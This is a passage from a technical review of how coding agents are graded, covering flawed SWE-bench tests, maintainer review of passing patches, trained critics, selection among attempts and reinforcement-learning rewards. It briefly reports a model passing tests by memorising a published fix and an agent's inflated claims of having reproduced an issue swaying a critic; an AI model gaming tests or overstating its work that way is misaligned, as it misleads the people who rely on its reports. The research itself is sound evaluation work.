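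Both teams started with patches that had passed, so they could find false passes (wrong work that passes) but not false failures (correct work that fails). OpenAI instead started with 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and unrequested features in 18.8%, and the remaining flawed tasks had other faults.

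The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It represents 82 faulty tasks, so even if the 362 tasks outside this group have no faults, 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. This is more than the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated.

Overly specific tests can also favour models that have memorised the published fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later release of the software.

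OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. In the engineers' review, only 9.4% of tasks had weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as their most common complaint. Most of the other faults, such as overly strict tests, make correct work fail.

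Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that tests mostly make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. The SWE-bench Pro results suggest that this isn't true of every benchmark. The conclusion may partly reflect how often researchers start with attempts that passed.

### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

Code can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

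After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted about 40% of the models' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human-written patches.

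Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to resolve the issue or broke other code, so part of the gap comes from false passes. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after review, which human developers normally get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

METR found little sign of false failures. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. Such tasks are more likely to have faulty tests. A maintainer may also reject a patch for its style even if it would pass a fair test.

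*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes every test as a proxy for what the user wants. It argues that a good reward must be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect the user's intent, and stay accurate as the model improves during training. Unit tests cost little to run and are fairly robust, but they "cover only a thin layer of intent". Language model judges cover more of the intent but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too expensive to use at scale.

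Unit tests miss different things in different kinds of work. A test can check that a web page's export button produces a file, but not that the page still looks right, so the Qwen team has an agent use the page in a live browser and score it against a rubric. In long projects, the specification leaves too much open for anyone to write all the tests in advance, so an agent inspects the finished code. For ordinary requests, the team trains on users' reactions and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one of its private benchmarks.

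### Correct answers in the wrong form

Mathematics has a simpler version of the `get_annotation` problem. Answer checkers use fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with a stored one. These rules can treat equivalent answers as different, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected more correct answers on harder problem sets and when stronger models wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the problems only strong models can solve tend to have answers that are harder to check.

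Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by one checker were correct. The checker most often rejected these correct answers because the stored answer or the model's answer contained ordinary words. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, while the 14% is a share of the correct ones. If 820 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker that misses 14% of them rejects 115 correct answers along with the 180 wrong ones, so 39% of the rejected answers are correct.

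A second model can recover some of these answers. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck only the answers the rules had rejected. Using the rules and this model together as the reward raised the trained model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. The second model could compare each answer with the stored one, whereas a critic that reads a coding agent's trace usually has no reference solution.

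### What a critic can repair

There are three separate complaints about tests: they contain errors, they measure only part of quality, and most real work has no tests. How much a critic can help depends on the labels used to train it.

| Complaint | Critic trained on test results | Critic trained on human outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests contain errors | Can average out isolated errors, but learns repeated ones | Can show which tests to check |
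| Tests measure only part of quality | Learns the same partial standard | Can learn more of what developers want |
| Most work has no tests | Can score it, but may be unreliable | Can score it, given enough outcome labels |

A critic trained on test results may be able to ignore errors like the `get_annotation` import. Nothing in the trace shows which name the tests require, so such errors are close to random for the critic and should partly cancel out over many tasks. Gaps in test coverage are more harmful, because the critic learns to accept whatever the tests regularly miss.

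The choice of tests also affects how far the labels can be trusted. Shum and colleagues mention only fail-to-pass tests when they explain how they labelled their critic's training traces. If they left out the pass-to-pass tests, a patch that resolved the issue but broke other features would have counted as a success.

A critic needs human judgements to learn what maintainers want beyond passing tests. METR's results show that tests miss much of what maintainers want, but also that the human labels are noisy, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Even the best critic that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained on real outcomes has learned only part of what maintainers want.

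The strongest reason to train a critic is that most work has no tests, and a critic needs only the trace. But Wang, Chen and colleagues showed that training on benchmark traces alone isn't enough.

Agents can also write the missing tests. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents remove a working feature from a project, then run the original code and record what it did to create tests for a rebuilt version. This produced 5,545 training tasks without relying on existing tests. However, the method needs a working version of the feature, so it can't be used when a developer asks for a new one, such as an export button.

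### The case for tests

Once someone has written a test, running it again takes very little effort. Ye and colleagues trained their agent on batches of 32 tasks with 32 attempts at each, so each training step needed 1,024 grades. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed about a third as many patches in total.

Tests also hold every model to the same standard. The result depends on what the code does, and a confident closing message can't change it. But a critic's score can depend on which model did the work. Some tests give inconsistent results, which repeated runs can expose. Ye and colleagues kept a task only if its tests failed in both runs on the unfinished code and passed in all four runs on the reference solution, with each run in a fresh environment.

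An engineer can fix a wrong test by editing the faulty line, such as one that imports `get_annotation`. The corrected test works for every past and future attempt, which is how Yu and colleagues could regrade a whole leaderboard. Generating their extra tests cost about $1.60 per task. A critic's error is spread across billions of parameters, so its developers have to retrain it and then check that they haven't introduced new errors.

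Teams can also drop tasks with bad tests. Ye and colleagues had an agent review attempted solutions and look for conflicts between the stated requirements and the test results. They rejected tasks with faulty tests and tasks that every attempt passed or every attempt failed. An agent trained on 3,000 of the remaining tasks did better on three benchmarks than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. One benchmark used tasks that had passed the same filter, which favoured the first agent, but the other two came from outside the project.

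The Qwen team used an agent to check whether each task's instructions were clear and matched its tests. The agent's best F1 score for judging whether tests matched instructions was 81%, measured against human labels. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

Repairing tests can be efficient because errors are often concentrated in a few tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of short programming problems in which fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes. But the new tests need checking too. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model wrongly rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on the reference solution before using it as a reward would catch that error.

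## Choosing among finished attempts with critics and with tests

Fair comparisons of selectors hide the benchmark's grading tests, because a system that could run them on its own attempts could trivially choose one that passes. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up. An agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the researchers store the resulting patches so that every selector chooses from the same set. They then grade the chosen patch with the hidden tests. They also use those tests to measure how often at least one of the eight patches passes, which is the success rate of a perfect selector.

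Most real work comes without tests, so the main alternative to a critic for choosing among finished attempts is a set of tests that the system writes itself from the request and the existing code.

### Tests that an agent writes

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to explore a project and write ten tests for the requested fix. Their selector keeps the patches that pass the most existing project tests, then from those picks the patch that passes the most new tests.

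One coding agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. Using newly written tests to choose among 26 attempts raised this to 43.7%, while a perfect selector would have reached 64.4%. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for correct and incorrect patches. Many passed on the original code, so they didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed on the human fix. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

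Newer models still write tests that reject many correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches already graded with the official tests.

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
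| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, but its tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. The researchers had removed tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce, so the models they evaluated would probably do better on ordinary requests.

In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests correctly failed on the broken code and passed on the human fix. But unlike the official tests, they did not check the order of the addresses, so they accepted a wrong patch. They also required an error when the setting was empty, although neither the request nor the official tests did, so they rejected a correct patch.

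Overly strict tests do less harm when there are many attempts, because only one correct patch has to pass. They do the most harm when every correct patch fails for the same reason. An agent can also build the same misunderstanding into both its code and its tests. For example, an agent that didn't realise an export should respect the date filter probably won't test for that either.

### How Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM

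Shum and colleagues built their critic, SWE-RM, from a Qwen language model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The critic reads the trace and the patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the request. Its score is

$$r=\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

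The team collected over 400,000 traces from two coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, running Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4. About 100,000 were usable. The team labeled the traces with fail-to-pass tests and dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because the tests for those tasks are often unfair.

Training critics on more traces improved selection up to about 25,000 traces and very little after that, but calibration kept improving. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 traces sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew, because one wrongly high score is enough to make a critic pick a bad attempt. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 traces, about seven times the error with 100,000.

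The ratio of successes to failures in the critic's training data mostly affected its calibration. When Qwen3-Coder-Max made the attempts, the calibration error was 0.121 with two successes per failure and 0.541 with eight failures per success. Yet the success rates of the chosen attempts were almost the same, at 71.0% and 70.6%. A critic trained mostly on failures tends to give every attempt a low score, which need not change how it ranks them.

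The length of trace that the critic could read made a larger difference:

| Maximum length (tokens) | Traces scored | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A trace over the limit gets no score, so the critic can't choose it even if the code is right. At 16,000 tokens, the critic can score almost no traces and does no better than a single attempt. The last increase in the limit adds only 0.5% of traces but 1.4 points, or seven tasks, so the gain must have another cause, possibly chance.

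### SWE-RM compared with tests

Shum and colleagues compared selectors on 32 attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agentless and DeepSWE are earlier coding systems whose selectors run tests written by a language model. DeepSWE also has a critic, and so does SWE-Gym.

| Selector | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
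| DeepSWE tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym critic | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE critic | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM beats the best tests by 7.0 points for the stronger model, or 35 tasks, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. But the older critics did slightly worse than DeepSWE's tests, so the result supports this critic more than critics in general. SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 traces, compared with 2,636 for the SWE-Gym critic, and could process traces eight times as long.

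This comparison used weak tests. DeepSWE's selector, which extends Jain and colleagues' method, improved Qwen3-Coder-Max by only 0.6 points. Tests written by a 2026 model might do much better. Shum and colleagues also compared SWE-RM with DeepSWE's tests and critic separately, although DeepSWE was designed to use the two together.

### New agents and tied scores

SWE-RM's advantage was much smaller when Yao and colleagues tested it on newer models. They used mini-SWE-agent, a different agent program from the two that produced SWE-RM's training data, and ran eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task.

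| Selector | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands' fixed rubric list, without the trained critic | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Adaptive Rubrics | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Perfect selector | 76.2% | 78.6% |

In Agentic Rubrics, a method from Raghavendra and colleagues, a model writes a checklist for each task. In Adaptive Rubrics, the model writing the checklist also sees the patches and summaries of all eight attempts, so the checklist can cover the points on which they differ. Even Adaptive Rubrics closed only 27% of the gap between random and perfect choice for Nemotron and 35% for Qwen. Yao and colleagues didn't evaluate selectors that run tests.

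The paper's own method, Contextual Early Reward, reached 67.6% and 71.4%, but it chooses among unfinished attempts rather than finished ones. It pauses the agent every 20 steps, scores the work so far and continues only from the most promising versions. It also uses lessons that GPT-5.6 Sol drew from other SWE-bench tasks with known test results. More than half of the lessons it retrieved came from the same software project as the current task.

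Yao and colleagues suggest that SWE-RM struggles with unfamiliar agents, because it trails their method by 6.0 points on Nemotron but only 3.8 on Qwen, whose family supplied much of SWE-RM's training data. However, SWE-RM beat random choice by almost the same amount on both, 3.0 and 3.1 points. The gap is wider on Nemotron because their method gained more there.

SWE-RM's gain here was smaller than the 7.6 and 10.4 points that Shum and colleagues reported, probably partly because it had eight attempts to choose from instead of 32. The change of models alone may matter less. In one of Shum and colleagues' experiments, a critic trained only on Claude's traces chose among Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts nearly as well as one trained on that model's own traces (70.6% against 71.0%). Changing the agent program could do more harm, because it alters the tools and the format of the whole trace.

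Tied scores are a separate problem. With Agentic Rubrics, two or more attempts shared the highest score on 57.2% of tasks for Nemotron and 88.8% for Qwen. A tie is harmless if all the tied attempts work, but otherwise the choice between them is a guess. Finer scores don't help unless they are accurate. OpenHands' fixed list produced ties on only 1.4% of tasks but still did no better than random choice.

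*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces ties between attempts without training a critic. Language models that grade attempts with a single number gave equal scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The method instead averages all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 14 and a 40% chance of a 15, and gives another attempt 90% and 10%. Both would normally get a 14, but their averages are 14.4 and 14.1. Moving from a single grade to 20 levels raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. The method scored 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, well below the 84.4% that a perfect selector would score.

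### Combining a critic with tests

Tests and critics make different mistakes, so a selector can use each to correct the other. Jain and colleagues also trained a critic, which reached 42.8% when choosing among 26 attempts, slightly below the 43.7% for tests. Selecting with both reached 51.0%.

Their hybrid keeps only the $n$ attempts with the highest critic scores. It then adds each one's critic score, which is between 0 and 1, to the number of new tests it passes. An attempt that passes fewer of the project's existing tests than the others gets no credit for the new ones. With $n=3$, the calculation could look like this:

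| Attempt | Critic's score | Existing tests | New tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | all pass | 7 | 7.9 |
| B | 0.8 | all pass | 7 | 7.8 |
| C | 0.6 | one fails | 9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | all pass | 10 | removed |

The critic therefore breaks ties like the one between A and B, and removes attempts like D before a bad test can favour them. Removing them raised the success rate from 49.8% to 51.0%. More than half of the hybrid's gain over the critic came from the project's existing tests, which raised the success rate from 42.9% to 47.4%.

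Running code also guards against a critic that gives too much weight to what the agent writes about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a critic on patches alone, without the rest of the trace, its success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, so the rest of the trace affects the score. They see this as a sign of bias. In one failed attempt, the critic seemed to be most influenced by the agent's claims that it had reproduced the issue and handled edge cases. But a trace also contains the output of commands the agent ran, which is real evidence, and losing it could explain some of the drop.

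Adding tests can help more than adding attempts. Increasing the attempts from 16 to 21 raised the hybrid's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. Those runs are also usually cheaper than extra attempts. However, the two results differ by only about five tasks.

### Why more attempts stop helping

More attempts make it more likely that at least one works, but they also give the selector more chances to choose a failed attempt that looks correct. The error rates of SWE-Critix, the critic Hu and Chong released in October 2026, show how quickly this becomes a problem.

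SWE-Critix writes an explanation before giving a yes-or-no verdict. GPT-5.5 produced its training explanations by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same issue and describing what made the difference. The critic was first trained to imitate these explanations, then trained on more traces with a reward for verdicts that matched the test result. These two stages raised its accuracy from 57% to 66% and then to 78%. Approving every trace would have scored 66%, because 66% of the test traces were successes. On the traces from R2E-Gym tasks, the final critic scored 62%, while approving everything would have scored 68%.

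The final critic approved 85% of successful attempts, but also 36% of failed ones. Hu and Chong haven't yet tested it on choosing among attempts. All its traces came from one model in one agent program, so its error rates may be higher with other models or programs.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for what such a critic can achieve. Let $a$ be the probability that an attempt both works and gets approval, and $s$ the probability that it gets approval at all. If the system submits a random approved attempt, or nothing when the critic rejects them all, its success rate with $N$ attempts is

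$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that the critic approves at least one attempt, and $a/s$ is the share of approved attempts that work. Extra attempts increase only the bracket, so the success rate cannot exceed $a/s$. On a hard task where 20% of attempts work, SWE-Critix's rates give $a=0.2\times0.85=0.17$ and $s=0.17+0.8\times0.36=0.458$, so the limit is 37%.

Picking the attempt that a critic scores highest also has a limit. Suppose that on one task the critic gives its top score to 30% of working attempts and 5% of failures. If 20 of 100 attempts work, 6 working attempts and 4 failures get the top score. With enough attempts, several will share that score, and a random pick among them will work 60% of the time.

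| Attempts | At least one works | Yes-or-no critic | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| 4 | 59% | 34% | 31% |
| 8 | 83% | 37% | 41% |
| 32 | over 99% | 37% | 58% |

A critic's choice can even be worse than a random pick. If the critic gave its top score to 5% of failures but only 2% of working attempts, the limit would be 9%, less than half the success rate of a random pick. This probably happened with Shum and colleagues' critics that had too little training data. The calculation assumes independent attempts at one task. The limit differs between tasks, so a benchmark average levels off more gradually.

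Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about unit tests that let wrong programs pass. They also accounted for the harm of submitting wrong work. In the example, the yes-or-no critic submits a failure 29% of the time with one attempt and 62% with eight. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a working feature does good, eight attempts are worse than one, and submitting nothing is better than either. In the paper's experiments on short programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when attempts cost nothing.

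### When to use which

When a project already has tests, a selector should run them first. They need no training, and they improved Jain and colleagues' critic more than any other single change. New tests are most useful for behaviour that the request states clearly, such as which rows an export contains. Strict tests reject many correct patches, so counting passes is safer than discarding an attempt for one failure. A critic is the better choice when the code can't easily be run, or when tests can't capture what the user wants. If both are available, the evidence favours combining them, although no published study compares a 2026 critic with tests written by a 2026 model.

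When an agent makes only one attempt, a critic shouldn't block the result unless a person can take over. In Iyengar's analysis of attempts by Jain and colleagues' agent, rejecting every attempt that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected attempts were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy used no threshold with one attempt, a low threshold with two, and a higher one with four or more.

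A selector's error rates can change with the kind of task and the model producing the answers. Iyengar found that, at the same threshold, 16 of 19 reward models approved more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. Resetting the threshold for each model removed the difference. One scoring method chose correctly on 86% to 93% of mathematics problems but about 43% of science questions. A single call to a language model judge did better on the science questions.

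A team that retests its selector should compare attempts at the same task. A critic's overall AUC can rise because it gives high scores to attempts at easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at any one task. The critic in Iyengar's analysis had an AUC of 0.79 across all attempts and 0.75 within tasks.

Switching to a better model may help more than adding a selector. Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded 61.6% of the time when SWE-RM chose among eight attempts, which together used about 25 million tokens per task. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model, succeeded 64.5% of the time with a single attempt that used 0.64 million tokens.

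## Rewarding an agent in training with critics, tests or both

Unlike choosing the best of several attempts, reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the agent, so a scoring error can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Coding agents usually learn from unit tests, but several teams have replaced the test results with a critic's scores or combined the two.

### Learning from groups of attempts

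Most recent methods have the agent make a group of attempts at one task and compare them with each other. Shum and colleagues use groups of 16. They convert each attempt's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only the attempts in the group. Training makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and actions from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four attempts at the export button pass the tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

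If all four attempts fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the agent solves a task in 5% of attempts, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail 44% of the time.

A critic's graded scores can still rank attempts with identical test results. In this example, all four attempts fail:

| Attempt | Advantage from tests | Critic's score | Advantage from critic |
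|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.53 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −1.07 |

Attempt A may have a working button that ignores the date filter, while D edits the wrong page. Training on the critic's scores moves the agent towards attempts like A, even though A doesn't pass.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Scores of 0.33, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 produce the same advantages as the scores in the table. If the four attempts are equally bad and these small differences are noise, the agent learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences.

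### SWE-RM's hybrid reward

Shum and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on software issues that come with tests, leaving out tasks that were too easy or too hard. They compared four rewards: tests alone, their critic SWE-RM alone, a poorly calibrated critic alone, and a hybrid reward that combines SWE-RM with the tests. If $s$ is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the hybrid reward is

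$$r=\begin{cases}1+s & \text{if the attempt resolves the issue}\\ s-0.5 & \text{if the agent never finishes}\\ s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table applies the formula to a group of three attempts with invented scores.

| Attempt | Critic's score | Hybrid reward | Advantage from hybrid | Advantage from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Unsolved | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.08 | −0.71 |
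| Unfinished | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.18 | −0.71 |

Tests alone give the unsolved and unfinished attempts the same low reward. The hybrid reward barely discourages the unsolved attempt, which the critic scores as nearly right, but discourages the unfinished one more strongly.

A solved attempt always earns at least 1 and an unsolved one at most 1, so the critic can't lift a failure above a success. This limits the damage from the critic's mistakes but doesn't correct errors in the tests. For example, a correct patch that fails the tests because it doesn't use the name `get_annotation` still ranks below any patch that passes. But if every attempt fails for that reason, the critic can favour the correct ones.

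The model trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt each, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With tests alone, the model improved slowly and soon levelled off. With SWE-RM alone, it improved faster at first but made weaker progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the critic's scores. They also tested the four trained models on other benchmarks:

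| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Training with SWE-RM alone worked about as well as training with the tests, so a good critic can replace the tests during training with little loss on these benchmarks. Training with a bad critic works much worse than training with either.

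The evidence for the hybrid reward is weaker. Its 3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks, and each result has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The Terminal Bench scores are consistent with a set of 80 tasks, which would make the lead there two tasks. The hybrid reward came first on all five benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all five tested the same trained models, so repeating the training could change the order. The hybrid reward also penalizes unfinished attempts, while Shum and colleagues describe the tests-only reward as using test results alone, so some of the gain could come from the penalty.

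### Why a critic that selects well can fail as a reward

Shum and colleagues' earlier pair of critics chose attempts about equally well, but one produced a stable training run and the other a collapse. Each had learned from 20,000 traces. The stable run's critic learned from several models and task collections, with two successes for every failure. The other critic learned only from Claude's traces on one task collection, with four failures for every success. It then had to score attempts by a Qwen model, so many of the traces it scored were probably unfamiliar.

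AUC explains part of the difference. A critic with an AUC of 0.77 ranks the failure above the success in 23% of pairs, and each of those pairs trains the agent toward the failure. The worse critic misranked almost one more pair in ten than the better one.

The case for calibration is less convincing. A critic that gives every attempt a score equal to the agent's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but all its advantages are zero, so the agent learns nothing. This contradicts Shum and colleagues' argument that a perfectly calibrated critic gives the same average update as the true results would. Halving all of a critic's scores would also ruin its calibration without changing the advantages, because the mean and standard deviation halve too.

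Calibration errors can still do harm if they differ between attempts at the same task, for example if a critic overrates long traces. They also matter in a hybrid reward, where halving the critic's scores reduces their weight relative to the tests. But poor ranking within tasks seems the more likely cause of the collapse. Shum and colleagues plotted both critics' scores for 32 attempts at each of eight tasks. The successful critic clearly separated successes from failures, while the other often gave successes low scores and failures high ones.

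As with selection, a team choosing a critic for training should therefore measure the critic's AUC within tasks, using attempts by the model it plans to train.

### Scoring only the first 40 steps

Test results arrive only when an attempt ends, which can take more than 60 steps. Yao and colleagues instead stopped each attempt after 40 steps and had a language model score the unfinished work against a rubric for that task. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B with this reward and with test rewards, using TMax, a published training recipe.

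| Reward | Part of the attempt used for training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 44.5% |
| Tests | All | 49.7% |
| Tests | First 40 steps | 49.8% |
| Rubric | First 40 steps | 51.6% |

Each figure averages three splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 training tasks and 200 test tasks. The rubric's lead of 1.9 points is small. The 95% margins of error are about one point, but they cover only random variation in testing, not differences between training runs. Training on only the first 40 steps made no difference when the reward came from tests, so shorter updates don't explain the lead.

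The saving in computation is clearer. Training with the rubric used 52.7% fewer tokens, including those the scoring model used, and attempts averaged 37 steps instead of 60. With test rewards, 34.3% of groups were unusable for training because every attempt got the same reward, even though the reward gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. With the rubric, the scoring process rejected only 9.9% of groups because their attempts were too similar to rank.

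The token count leaves out the work of making the rubrics, which depended on test results. GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier attempts at each training task, with their test results, and wrote criteria to distinguish them. The researchers kept criteria that improved agreement with the tests. They then searched for better weights for these criteria, which raised agreement from 66.4% to 72.9% on pairs of attempts left out of the search. The method therefore needs tests before training but not during it. In preliminary experiments, rubrics that a weaker model wrote without this supervision couldn't match test rewards.

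Once training was under way, the rubric scores and test rewards ranked only 60.9% of pairs in the same order. Yao and colleagues counted tied rubric scores as disagreements and excluded pairs with equal test rewards. Some disagreements don't come from errors in the rubric scores, because the test rewards also depend on what the agent did after step 40. By the researchers' calculation, averaging over the 16 groups in each update cuts the random part of the error to a quarter, but it doesn't remove an error that favours the same bad behaviour in every group.

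The small task pool probably favoured the rubric. The original TMax model trained on 14,600 tasks, compared with 250 per split here. The test-reward runs reached their best validation results early and then levelled off. A rubric can still give different scores to attempts at a familiar task once they all pass, but this is less useful when new tasks are plentiful.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than the 9-billion-parameter model being trained, and its criteria can contain hints about the solution. For one Django task, a criterion rewarded the agent for using each contradictory query to rule out an explanation of the bug. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge of the tasks. Training with equally detailed rubrics that don't draw on a stronger model would help to separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of detailed rubrics.

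### Weighting a critic by its agreement with tests

Another way to limit a critic's mistakes is to give its scores more weight when they agree with the tests. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, calculate the advantage for each attempt as

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage from the tests, $S_i$ is the advantage from the critic's scores, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores within the group. It is positive if attempts that pass tend to get higher scores, and negative if they tend to get lower ones. In this example, $\rho$ is 0.45:

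| Attempt | Tests | Critic's score | $A_i$ | $S_i$ | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.31 |
| B | Pass | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| C | Fail | 0.6 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.96 |
| D | Fail | 0.2 | −1 | −1.4 | −1.31 |

The critic makes A count for more than B, but its mistake in scoring C above B has little effect. If $\rho$ is zero, the critic has no influence. If $\rho$ is negative, the formula reverses the critic's scores.

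This safeguard removes one of the main benefits of a critic, which is ranking attempts when the tests provide no training signal. If every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, there is no correlation to calculate, so the critic can't rank them. SWE-RM's hybrid reward does rank these attempts, but it has no protection if the critic's ranking is wrong.

Cao and He train the critic alongside the agent, on the same attempts. The critic learns to predict the test result and name the type of failure, such as a timeout. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% when trained with tests alone. On the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, it scored 18.3%, compared with 14.6%. Across three training runs, the 95% interval for that gain was 1.9 to 5.5 points.

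These scores don't isolate the effect of training, because the system also uses the critic after training to choose which attempts to run and to suggest repairs. A fairer comparison removes the critic only from the training reward, which lowered the average on the six programming benchmarks to 45.2%. Keeping the critic but setting $\rho$ to 1 in every group gave 46.0%, so most of the benefit depended on the weighting.

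In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use tests to check the critic directly. Their critic proposes one way the work might fail, and an outside program checks the proposal. For an export button, the critic might propose a test with an empty date range. If the code fails a valid test, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the agent gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.6 in code generation. It beat earlier systems that used either a reward model or test results as the reward, while using only 9% of the training data. The method doesn't require every test to be written in advance, but it still needs a program that can determine the right result for each proposed test.

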